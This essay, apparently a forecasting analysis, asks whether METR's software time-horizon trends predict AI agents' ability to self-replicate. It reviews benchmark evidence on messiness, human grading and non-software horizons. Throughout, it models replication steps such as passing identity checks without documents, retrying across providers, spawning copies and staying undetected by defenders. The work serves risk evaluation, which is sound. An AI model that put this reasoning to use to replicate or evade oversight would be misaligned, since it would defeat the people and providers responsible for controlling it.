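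Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. A second, weaker component in the data slightly favours the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the resulting gains didn't extend to every other ability.

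In the deep world, replication ability would improve automatically with software ability, but in the contingent world it would improve only where developers had a reason to work on it. Developers have commercial reasons to make agents better at using websites, writing to customers and keeping accounts, which are a good part of earning money and signing up for services. But customers seem unlikely to pay for an agent that hides from its cloud provider. So in the contingent world, software horizons might track the early steps of replication fairly well but not the last step, hiding.

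### When length is not what makes a task hard

The time-horizon method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This holds well on METR's suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

An identity check may be an exception. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a 95% chance of success on a five-minute check, but the agent could still lack the passport it needs even if its horizon doubled ten times.

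METR found other tasks of this kind when it tried to extend its method beyond software. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

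Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To check, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions are labeled with how much of the video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

METR suspects that the number of steps explains this. When a task is a series of steps that must all succeed, a longer task has more steps, so AI systems fail it more often. But a question about an hour of video may need no more steps than a question about a minute. An identity check looks more like the video question. It is close to a single pass-or-fail step, and its duration measures only how quickly people with the right documents pass.

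Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth more than $1 million in total. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price range, even though higher-priced jobs should take longer and so be harder. This is a bigger problem than the video result because the work is so close to what METR measures. METR still had no explanation for it in its note on the limits of time horizons.

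METR excludes any benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models on it have a slope β below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the slope of 0.6 typical of METR's own suite.

When β is low, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If a measurement error raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, the horizon comes out 1.6 times too long when β is 0.6, three times too long when β is 0.25, and more than 270 times too long when β is 0.05.

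This rule could invalidate the constant-lag argument. An evaluator could time people on 50 replication steps, run agents on the same steps and fit the slopes. If most of the slopes fell below 0.25, the replication horizon would not be meaningful, so the evaluator couldn't calculate its ratio to the software horizon or the delay between them. The evaluator could still report a success rate for each step, but couldn't extrapolate those rates from METR's curve.

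The video and SWE-Lancer results are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because neither measured tasks by human working time. A person can skip through a video, and a client's price may depend on urgency or poor bargaining as well as hours. METR finds that human time, even when estimated, often correlates well with success, and it cautions against using video length or price instead.

Some smaller-scale results are cleaner exceptions to the link between human completion time and AI success. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, times supplied by experts were strongly related to success for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the sample was small and noisy. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a set of files. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question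 less specific about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, which wasn't there.

Whether a third case counts as an exception depends on who is timed. One issue in METR's own repository required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes, and models failed it in all of about 30 runs. But a contractor needed 93 minutes, and none of the models had a horizon above 40 minutes, so their failure was unsurprising by the contractor's time.

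A defender of time horizons can make the same argument about identity checks. The agent has no documents, so it should be compared with a person who has none. On some benchmarks where people often fail, METR already counts the total time spent if people try one after another until somebody succeeds, which is roughly the time per attempt divided by the success rate. If one in a hundred people without documents passed a ten-minute check, the check would count as about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours, and an agent's failure would fit the curve.

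The adjustment restores the link between length and difficulty, but the 17 hours reflect how strict the check is rather than hours of work. The company that runs the check could change its strictness in an afternoon.

### Opponents who respond

A bank's fraud check may well get harder as agents get better at passing it, because the bank then has a reason to change it, whereas a software bug doesn't get harder to fix as agents improve. An agent that passed the check in March could fail it in June without any change in the agent, so the March result would no longer be useful, even though it was accurate at the time.

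METR's messiness score includes a factor for whether a task has competitors that actively exploit the agent's weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues think competition probably makes tasks harder, because an agent must plan strategically and predict what the other side will do. Competition also makes mistakes more damaging, as in chess, where a single blunder can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning.

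Opponents who adapt also slow the rate of improvement. Suppose that an agent's horizon on some check doubles every *T*<sub>A</sub> months, while the defenders make the check harder at a pace equivalent to doubling its length every *T*<sub>D</sub> months. The success rate depends on the ratio of the two, and the doubling time of that ratio is given by

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{net}}} = \frac{1}{T_A} - \frac{1}{T_D}$$

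If the agent's horizon doubles every four months and the difficulty doubles every six, the ratio of horizon to difficulty doubles only once a year. If both double every four months, agents become more capable but their success rate stays the same. If defenders improve even faster, the success rate falls. These rates are hypothetical, and METR's tasks are mostly static, so they can't be used to estimate the real ones.

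Defenders will tighten their checks only so far, because stricter checks also turn away honest customers. A provider that loses little to fraud has little reason to tighten them, and it might never notice a handful of agents among millions of accounts. The agent can also look for the provider that is slowest to adapt. And agents are getting better at dealing with opponents. Kwa and colleagues noticed large gains from older to newer models on tasks that involved defeating an opposing strategy.

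Those gains probably don't carry over in full. The opponents in METR's tasks were presumably fixed programs, whereas a fraud team can learn from its losses and use the latest models itself. A bank also needn't explain why it rejected an application, and each rejection may count against the next application. Agents did badly on two METR tasks with a similar structure, in which they had to guess a hidden function and were penalized for every query. Those tasks were among the hardest in the suite for their length, but that finding covers models up to early 2025 and may well be out of date.

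The argument from opponents is therefore strongest for staying in operation, where opponents have months to notice and respond, and weakest for a single sign-up with a careless provider.

### The weakest step

An agent that is fairly good at every step of replication may still be unlikely to complete them all. If there are six steps and the agent has an independent 80% chance of success at each, it completes all six about 26% of the time (0.8<sup>6</sup>).

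Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled an agent as having a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that METR's software tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

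The steps of replication probably differ in difficulty much more than the minutes of a software task do. Suppose five of the six steps each succeed 80% of the time and the identity check succeeds only 5% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 1.6% of the time. Making the other five steps perfect would raise that to only 5%, while raising the identity check to 50% and leaving the others at 80% would raise it to 16%. A software horizon mainly measures progress on steps other than the one that limits success.

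Multiplying the probabilities can be too pessimistic, because it assumes that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. If the same attempts tend to go well throughout, six steps at 80% could succeed together as often as 80% of the time. Ord has since revised his model in this direction. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate change over the course of a task. Hamilton's curve can be written as

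$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original constant rate, and a *k* below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, usually about 0.6. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, that raises the predicted success rate from 0.1% to 6%. On a task a tenth as long, it lowers it from 93% to 84%.

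It isn't clear why the failure rate falls. Agents may have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that an older GPT-4 model had failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Another possibility, which Ord raised in 2025, is that some tasks are easier per minute than others. The easy ones would make up most of the successes at long durations, so the average failure rate would fall even if it stayed constant within each task. In that case, the falling average wouldn't make an agent more likely to pass a particular hard check. Under either explanation, an agent can't complete a chain of steps more often than it completes the step it fails most.

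An agent can improve its odds on a difficult step by retrying it. If each try has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent tries have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of at least one success. A chain made up of this step and five others that each succeed 80% of the time then works 21% of the time instead of 1.6%.

Whether attempts are independent depends on why they fail. Suppose one provider in ten accepts the agent half the time and the other nine never do, so the average success rate is 5%. Twenty attempts, each at a provider chosen at random from a large number, would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Twenty attempts at a single randomly chosen provider would succeed only 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the agent would pick one that never accepts it. If providers shared information about rejected applicants, even attempts at different providers would be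 less independent.

A failure can also prevent further tries, for instance if the provider bans the account or the agent runs out of money. The table shows an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in up to twenty tries, if each try has a 5% chance of working.

| Chance that a failed try is the last | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

A one-in-ten risk of a ban cuts the chance of success by about half. If the first failure always leads to a ban, allowing retries doesn't improve the chance of success at all.

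The calculation also depends on whether one copy has to succeed or many. Only one has to succeed to get started. If a hundred copies each had an independent 1.6% chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one did would be about 80%. The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. Once the copies are running, having more of them can increase the risk of discovery. If each copy had an independent 1% chance per month of exposing the whole group, a hundred copies would have only a 37% chance of staying hidden for a month.

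On the other hand, a population of agents can survive even if each copy is eventually shut down. With an 80% chance of avoiding shutdown each month, few agents would last a year, but the average one would last five months. If each copy set up more than one working successor in that time, the population could keep growing. How hard that is depends on which steps each new copy must repeat. If every copy needed its own identity check, the agent would face the 5% step each time. If one account could rent many machines, the agent would face that check only once, and setting up the copies would be mostly technical work of the kind METR measures.

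### Where the two cases part

In both cases, agents could be much worse at replication than at software, so poor results today don't show which case is right. The cases differ over whether the gap is stable, which it must be for the constant-lag argument to hold. On the sceptical view, agents may barely improve at some steps as they make general progress, and their success on those steps may change suddenly when a provider drops a check or adds a new one. METR's comparison of its tidier and messier tasks is relevant here because it separates the level of performance from the rate of improvement.

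The two sides also disagree about how agents will progress in fields where they start far behind. METR's comparison included only one area with short horizons, computer use, so METR couldn't tell whether such areas generally catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look more uniform than it is.

Direct tests of the replication steps would be more informative, particularly if they also timed people on the same steps. If agents' success rate falls steadily as the time people take rises, the software curve may be usable after some adjustment. If agents nearly always pass some ten-minute steps and nearly always fail others, length is the wrong measure for predicting their success.

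The remaining disagreement is about behaviour outside tests. A benchmark usually gives the agent a fresh start on every run, while a real provider may remember the agent's last attempt. Only a record of agents acting in the world can show how often they recover from rejection and how long their accounts last once someone objects.

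## Whether messiness lowers performance or slows its growth

METR tested on its own tasks whether the messy features of real work hold agents back. If messiness only lowers success rates, agents could be far worse at replication than at software and still improve at both at the same pace, but if it also slows improvement, the gap will widen. Kwa and colleagues found that messiness clearly lowered performance but saw no sign that it slowed improvement. Even their messiest tasks are tidier than the hardest steps of replication, so applying either result to those steps requires a lot of extrapolation.

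### Sixteen features of messy work

Two METR contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of 16 features. METR chose features it expected to be common in real work and to affect how well agents do. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

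METR has not published scores for replication steps. As an illustration, the table below applies shortened versions of METR's definitions to four such steps. "Payment" means paying a hosting bill from an account the agent already controls. "Identity check" means an application by an agent with no documents of its own. "Cloud account" means signing up with a provider that asks only for an email address and a payment method, then starting a server. "Staying undetected" means running for a month while others look for the agent.

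| Feature | A task has it if... | Payment | Identity check | Cloud account | Staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | it represents real work that nobody has cut down to an easier piece | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limited resource | success depends on wise use of something the agent can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
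| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changing environment | things that matter change even if the agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear causes | the agent can't easily tell its own effects from other events | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No fully automatic scoring | a person has to judge some of the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
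| Unstated purpose | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear scoring | the agent doesn't know exactly what counts, which makes the best action uncertain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit the agent's weaknesses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No way to check | the task offers no means of checking an answer partway through | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
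| Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others live, or run several processes at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | the agent must change part of itself or build itself a tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information seeking | the agent must find out things it could not have known beforehand | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
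| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **10** | **2** | **13** |

Someone else could reasonably score these steps differently. If the provider let applicants resubmit without limit, the identity check would lose three points (limited resource, hard to reset and irreversible mistakes) and score 7. A live video interview would add a point for real-time coordination, raising the score to 11. A cloud provider with an automated fraud filter would add points for opponents and unclear scoring, and perhaps one for a failed attempt being hard to reset, for a total of 5.

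The steps vary widely in messiness, though. Paying a bill and opening a simple cloud account are less messy than the average task in METR's suite. The identity check is roughly as messy as the suite's messiest tasks, or messier, and staying undetected is well outside anything METR tested.

A step with a low messiness score can still be hard for agents. None of the 16 features covers persuading a person, and none covers using a mouse or a graphical interface, where agents' time horizons are much shorter than on software tasks. For example, an agent could fail at a payment with a score of 2 because it can't use the bank's website.

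### How much messiness lowers success

To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues subtracted the success rate predicted from each task's length from its observed success rate, then fitted a straight line relating these differences to messiness. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. The line's R² was 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained.

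Suppose tasks of average messiness, a score of 3.2, go as well as their length predicts. An agent then succeeds half the time on such a task if it is exactly as long as the agent's horizon. For a task of the same length with a score of 8, the highest in METR's suite, the line predicts a success rate of 50 − 8.1 × 4.8, or about 11%. At 10, the illustrative score for the identity check, it predicts −5%, and at 13 it predicts −29%. A success rate can't be negative, so the straight line must fail before it reaches the messiest steps of replication. Kwa and colleagues offered it only as a rough way to convey the size of the effect.

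One repair is to apply the penalty to the odds of success, as the time-horizon curve already does for length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t) - \gamma\,(m - 3.2)\big)$$

Here *m* is the messiness score and γ is the penalty per point. Near 50%, a change of one unit inside the outer bracket changes *p* by about 0.25, so a drop of 0.081 per point requires γ = 0.081/0.25, or about 0.32. With a slope β of 0.6, one point of messiness lowers *p* as much as making the task 1.45 times longer.

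| Messiness score | Straight line | Penalty on the odds | Equivalent change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 1.6 times longer |
| 3.2 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 8 | 11% | 17% | 6 times shorter |
| 10 | −5% | 10% | 13 times shorter |
| 13 | −29% | 4% | 39 times shorter |

These figures are possible, and a horizon 13 to 39 times shorter is consistent with the gaps assumed in the constant-lag argument. But they depend heavily on the slope. With the shallower slope implied by Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, about 0.41, the factors in the last two rows rise to roughly 40 and 200. METR has no tasks with messiness scores above 8, so its data can't show whether the repaired formula is any better there than the straight line.

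It is also not certain what the 8.1 measures, because the paper defines the excess success rate in two ways. The plot of this result uses the difference between the observed and predicted rates, but a later appendix divides that difference by the predicted rate. If the regression used the divided version, each point would remove 8.1% of the predicted rate. The identity check would then come out at 22%, and the line wouldn't reach zero until a score of about 15.5.

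Two biases push the estimate in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is bigger. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the features partly because they thought current models struggled with them, which probably makes the penalty look larger than it is. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the time-horizon curve may already include some of the harm from messiness as an effect of length, leaving less of it to appear in the differences.

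A bigger problem for replication is that the messiness score adds features together as if each affected performance independently. METR's transcripts suggest that some features make the effects of others worse. In one task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface, and the instructions mentioned a local file documenting it. Even successful agents typically guessed how the interface worked first and read the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it.

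On METR's tasks, a bad guess like this wastes a few seconds. In an identity check, it could use up an application and leave a rejection on record. Guessing does far more harm when a task that needs information seeking also has irreversible mistakes, so a messiness score of 10 could lower performance by much more than the sum of ten separate penalties.

Messiness can also improve a model's performance. In the search task, scrambling the file names slowed people down but made o1 more successful. People took 24 minutes on the original and 53 minutes on the scrambled version. For tasks of those lengths, a curve with o1's 39-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts success rates of about 60% and 43%. o1 actually succeeded 34% of the time on the original, 26 points below the prediction, and 50% of the time on the scrambled version, 7 points above it.

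The original instructions had misled o1 with a phrase that wasn't in the files. METR removed the phrase when it scrambled the names, so the result can't show the effect of scrambling the names alone. It does show that a change that makes a task harder for people may remove an obstacle for an agent. Conversely, a sign-up form could contain a detail that no person would notice but that stops an agent every time.

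### Whether it slows improvement

To test whether messiness slows growth, Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a tidier and a messier half and tracked models' success rates on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no evidence of a plateau or a much slower trend on the messier half. The comparison can't go back further because earlier models, such as GPT-3, scored zero on the messier tasks.

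This is the best direct evidence that the rates of progress match, as the constant-lag argument assumes. The way METR chose the messiness features arguably makes the evidence stronger. If METR picked them because early-2025 models found them difficult, those models should look especially poor on the messier half, which would make progress on that half up to early 2025 look slower than it was. METR still found about the same progress on both halves.

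However, equal gains in percentage points don't imply equal growth in the time horizon. If success on one group of tasks rises from 10% to 50%, the log odds rise by 2.2, which at a slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to 3.7 doublings of the horizon. If success on another group rises from 30% to 70%, the log odds rise by 1.7, or 2.8 doublings. Both groups gain 40 points, but over the 28 months of METR's comparison the doubling times would be 7.6 and 9.9 months. The group that started lower improves faster in this hypothetical example, but METR's comparison could miss a difference of this size in either direction.

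The comparison also includes less messiness than it appears to. The 40-point rise is for tasks under an hour, and Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their short tasks have high messiness scores, because longer tasks tend to be messier. The messier half of the tasks under an hour must therefore be mostly mildly messy.

Which features make a task messy also matters. Limited resources, irreversible mistakes, changing environments and opponents are rare in METR's suite, so tasks in the messier half must get most of their points from other features, such as coming from real life or offering no way to check an answer. Staying undetected has all four of these rare features, and the identity check has three.

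METR's result therefore supports equal growth across modest differences in messiness, and most of those differences are not the kinds that make replication hard. Slower growth on the messier half would have seriously weakened the constant-lag argument, so the result is somewhat reassuring for those who use the software trend. But a task with a messiness score of 13 could still follow a different trend.

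### When people do the grading

Automatic scoring is the most consistent difference between METR's suite and real work, and METR has also tested models without it. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, without filtering out issues that a program couldn't check. Maintainers graded the results by hand, from 0 for work that needed fundamental changes to 1 for work they could accept as it was.

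All three models scored zero on every attempt at three of the six tasks (METR had split one issue into two) and almost zero on a fourth. On the shorter half of the split issue, Claude scored a perfect 1 on all five attempts, while GPT-4o scored zero on all five. The scores fitted the time-horizon curve reasonably well when task length was measured by contractors' times. However, contractors had trouble because they often didn't know the tools and had to look them up, while the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase.

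For replication, the contractor is probably the right comparison, because an agent signing up with a new provider also lacks a maintainer's years of experience with that provider's systems. On this evidence, grading by hand doesn't by itself move agents' results off the curve. But the test covered only six pieces of work, and four of them had scores at or near zero, so it could hardly have shown a further penalty.

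METR found a much larger effect when it graded the same work with tests and by hand. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the original programmers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough to accept without changes.

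The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem: faulty core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and code that was hard to read or maintain. All 15 submissions had at least three of these. Fixing a submission that had passed the tests would have taken an estimated 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job.

Most of the other problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Formatting was faulty in 75% of the submissions that passed and 73% of those that failed, and tests were inadequate in 100% and 91%, respectively. Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed, so these percentages are very rough. If the pattern is real, it supports the sceptics, because an agent can get better at what automated scoring measures without getting better at what a reviewer wants.

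METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a later, larger study with better controls. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The pull requests covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell them which changes came from a person and which from a model. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68.

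After this adjustment, maintainers' approval was still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. That is a solid result about the level. METR also found that approval improved more slowly, by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. It regards this as only weak evidence, and there are good reasons to agree:

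- When METR counted only models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.
- On the project scikit-learn, the sign reversed. Approval rose faster than the automatic score, by about 12 points a year, although that figure is also noisy.
- Without the adjustment for inconsistent reviewers, the difference was 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which looks convincing. Dividing by 0.68 makes the growth in approval almost one and a half times as steep, so the size of the slowdown depends a lot on a correction that METR estimated from just 47 human changes.

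METR also converted the two sets of grades into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratio between the columns rises from about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, then falls to about 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code was of much lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. The ratio varies this much even though both sets of grades come from the same attempts at the same bugs, so a fixed ratio between software and identity checks seems unlikely. Some of the variation must be noise, however, because most SWE-bench bugs are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate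 to get many of these horizons. The interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which METR calls too wide to take seriously.

The agents in both studies had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human programmer would usually get to revise. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models lack the ability to produce acceptable code. It also suggests that performance on these softer goals may be lagging behind performance on the core code but growing at a similar pace. Progress on the softer goals may depend a good deal on whether language models can judge quality well enough to reward it in training.

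This matters most for an agent that tries to earn money honestly. A client judges the work much as a maintainer would, and may refuse to pay for code that only passes its tests. But clients tend to ask for revisions, which would give the agent a second chance that METR's studies left out. Launching a server is closer to automatic scoring, since the server either starts or doesn't. Bank reviewers, like maintainers, apply standards the agent can't fully see, but they are much less likely to explain what went wrong and invite another try.

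### Easy checks and hard judgements

The gap between work that is easy to check and work that needs judgement widened, or at least became easier to see, in 2026. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reports that AI can already do weeks-long coding tasks that consist of rebuilding an existing program in a different programming language. The existing program defines the correct answer, so the agent's goal is unusually precise.

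*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, puts agents' horizons at more than a hundred hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's own suite, which has looser instructions. If both figures are roughly right, how clearly a task is specified can change the horizon by a factor of eight or more, even within software. However, the hundred-hour figure is an informed impression from a few examples, and METR hasn't measured it.

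The capability findings behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) are similar. Agents were strong where progress was easy to verify and much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. METR's examples of easily verified work were rebuilding existing software, finding security vulnerabilities and making programs run faster. The open-ended challenges it set the agents ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

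Replication requires abilities on both sides of this division. Finding vulnerabilities is on the strong side, so the software-only route to obtaining computers benefits most from agents' recent progress. Staying undetected is on the weak side because it consists almost entirely of stealth and anticipating opponents. The gap between starting copies and keeping them running may therefore have grown over the past two years, even though both abilities improved. METR's finding can't confirm this because it describes a single month and doesn't quantify the weakness.

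Agents may do better on tasks that are easy to check because they can check their work as they go, or because AI companies can most readily use these tasks for training, which gives agents more practice at them. If agents need a way to check their work as they go, their progress on identity checks should stay slow, since a bank will never provide one. If they mostly need practice, a company could produce a sudden improvement by training its agents on realistic simulated applications.

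METR's suite should offer some help in choosing between these explanations, because different models tend to do better or worse than their horizons predict on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 in Kwa and colleagues' data. Some shared property of the tasks other than length must be responsible. In 2026 an independent analyst tried to identify it using task data from METR. The analyst put GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and had it grade about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could easily undo its mistakes, whether the task resembled likely training material, and whether the task needed new ideas. The analyst then compared these grades with how much better or worse four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had done than their curves predicted.

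The analysis found almost no evidence of the expected effects. The three properties the analyst had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was opposite to the expected direction. Of the other properties, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

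This appears to contradict the 8.1-point penalty that METR had found a year earlier, but the two analyses differ in several ways that could explain it. METR added up 16 features, and a total can reveal an effect that is too weak to detect in any single feature. METR also used human labels, while the later analysis relied on a language model whose grades the analyst had only spot-checked. Finally, the later analysis covered models that were a year newer. Kwa and colleagues had warned that a correction for messiness would work less well on models released long after their analysis, because they had chosen the features with the weaknesses of early-2025 models in mind. If agents have since overcome some of those weaknesses, the 8.1-point penalty is out of date, and so are the success rates calculated from it above.

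The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the difference is bigger outside METR's suite than within it. A program could grade every task in the analysis, and nearly all the tasks were in software, machine learning or security. Ease of checking can't explain much of the variation among tasks that are all fairly easy to check, even if it explains most of the difference between those tasks and an identity check.

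## Time horizons outside software

METR's own suite can't show how much agents' abilities vary between fields, so in July 2025 METR estimated horizons for other benchmarks, in subjects from competition mathematics to robotics, and for Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons grew at fairly similar rates in most of these fields but differed in length. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that gap lasts and horizons double every four months, computer use should run about two years behind software. Enough time has now passed to test this prediction.

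### From a published score to a horizon

On its own tasks, METR has the result of every attempt and a human time for every task. A published benchmark usually provides much less: an average score and some idea of how long the tasks take people. METR's solution was to work out which horizon would have produced that score. If a benchmark has *n* tasks with human times *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, a model with horizon *h* and slope β should have an average score of

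$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t_i)\big)$$

METR then looks for the *h* that makes *S* match the published score.

METR could fit both *h* and β when a benchmark reported results by task, or separately for easier and harder groups of tasks. An overall score alone can't determine both, so when that was all METR had, it assumed that β was 0.6, which is typical of its own suite.

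The effect of that assumption depends on the score. The table shows the horizons that different slopes would imply for a benchmark where every task takes a person 2 minutes.

| Score | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 seconds | 24 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 30 hours | 1 hour | 19 minutes |

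The slope does not affect the horizon estimate when a model scores 50% on a benchmark. When a model scores 95%, the highest estimate is more than 90 times the lowest, so a benchmark that models have nearly solved is almost useless for estimating a horizon.

Errors in the human times matter too, although a uniform error changes only the level of the time horizons. Even on its own suite, METR reports error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent models. The estimates for other fields are presumably rougher, so error could account for a twofold or threefold difference between two fields, but is much less likely to account for a fortyfold one.

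### The results in 2025

In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes on METR's suite, well inside that range, so METR's tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy or hard for models of the time.

Computer use was the outlier, with horizons of only a minute or two on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, and WebArena, which has similar tasks on copies of everyday websites. These horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons, though. METR attributes the short horizons partly to poor perception. It also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The models of 2025 seem to have been far better at work they could do entirely in text than at work that required vision.

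Self-driving was the exception, with slower growth. Because drives have no fixed length, the horizon can be measured as the time a car has an even chance of driving before a person must take over. METR estimated that this horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year for Tesla's software, or once every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years, compared with 512-fold for one that doubles every four months.

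METR's result for Tesla's self-driving software is the clearest evidence that AI can improve much more slowly in another field than in software. Like a replicating agent's task of staying in operation, driving has no set end, involves people who react to what the system does, and can be ended by one bad mistake. But Tesla's software is a specialized system running on a car's onboard computer, whereas a replicating agent would probably use the same general-purpose models that are improving at software. METR's result therefore doesn't show that those models would improve slowly at tasks similar to driving.

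### Why computer use matters for replication

Companies often build sign-up forms, payment pages and account consoles for people with a screen and a mouse, so opening a cloud account is more likely to require computer use than running a server is.

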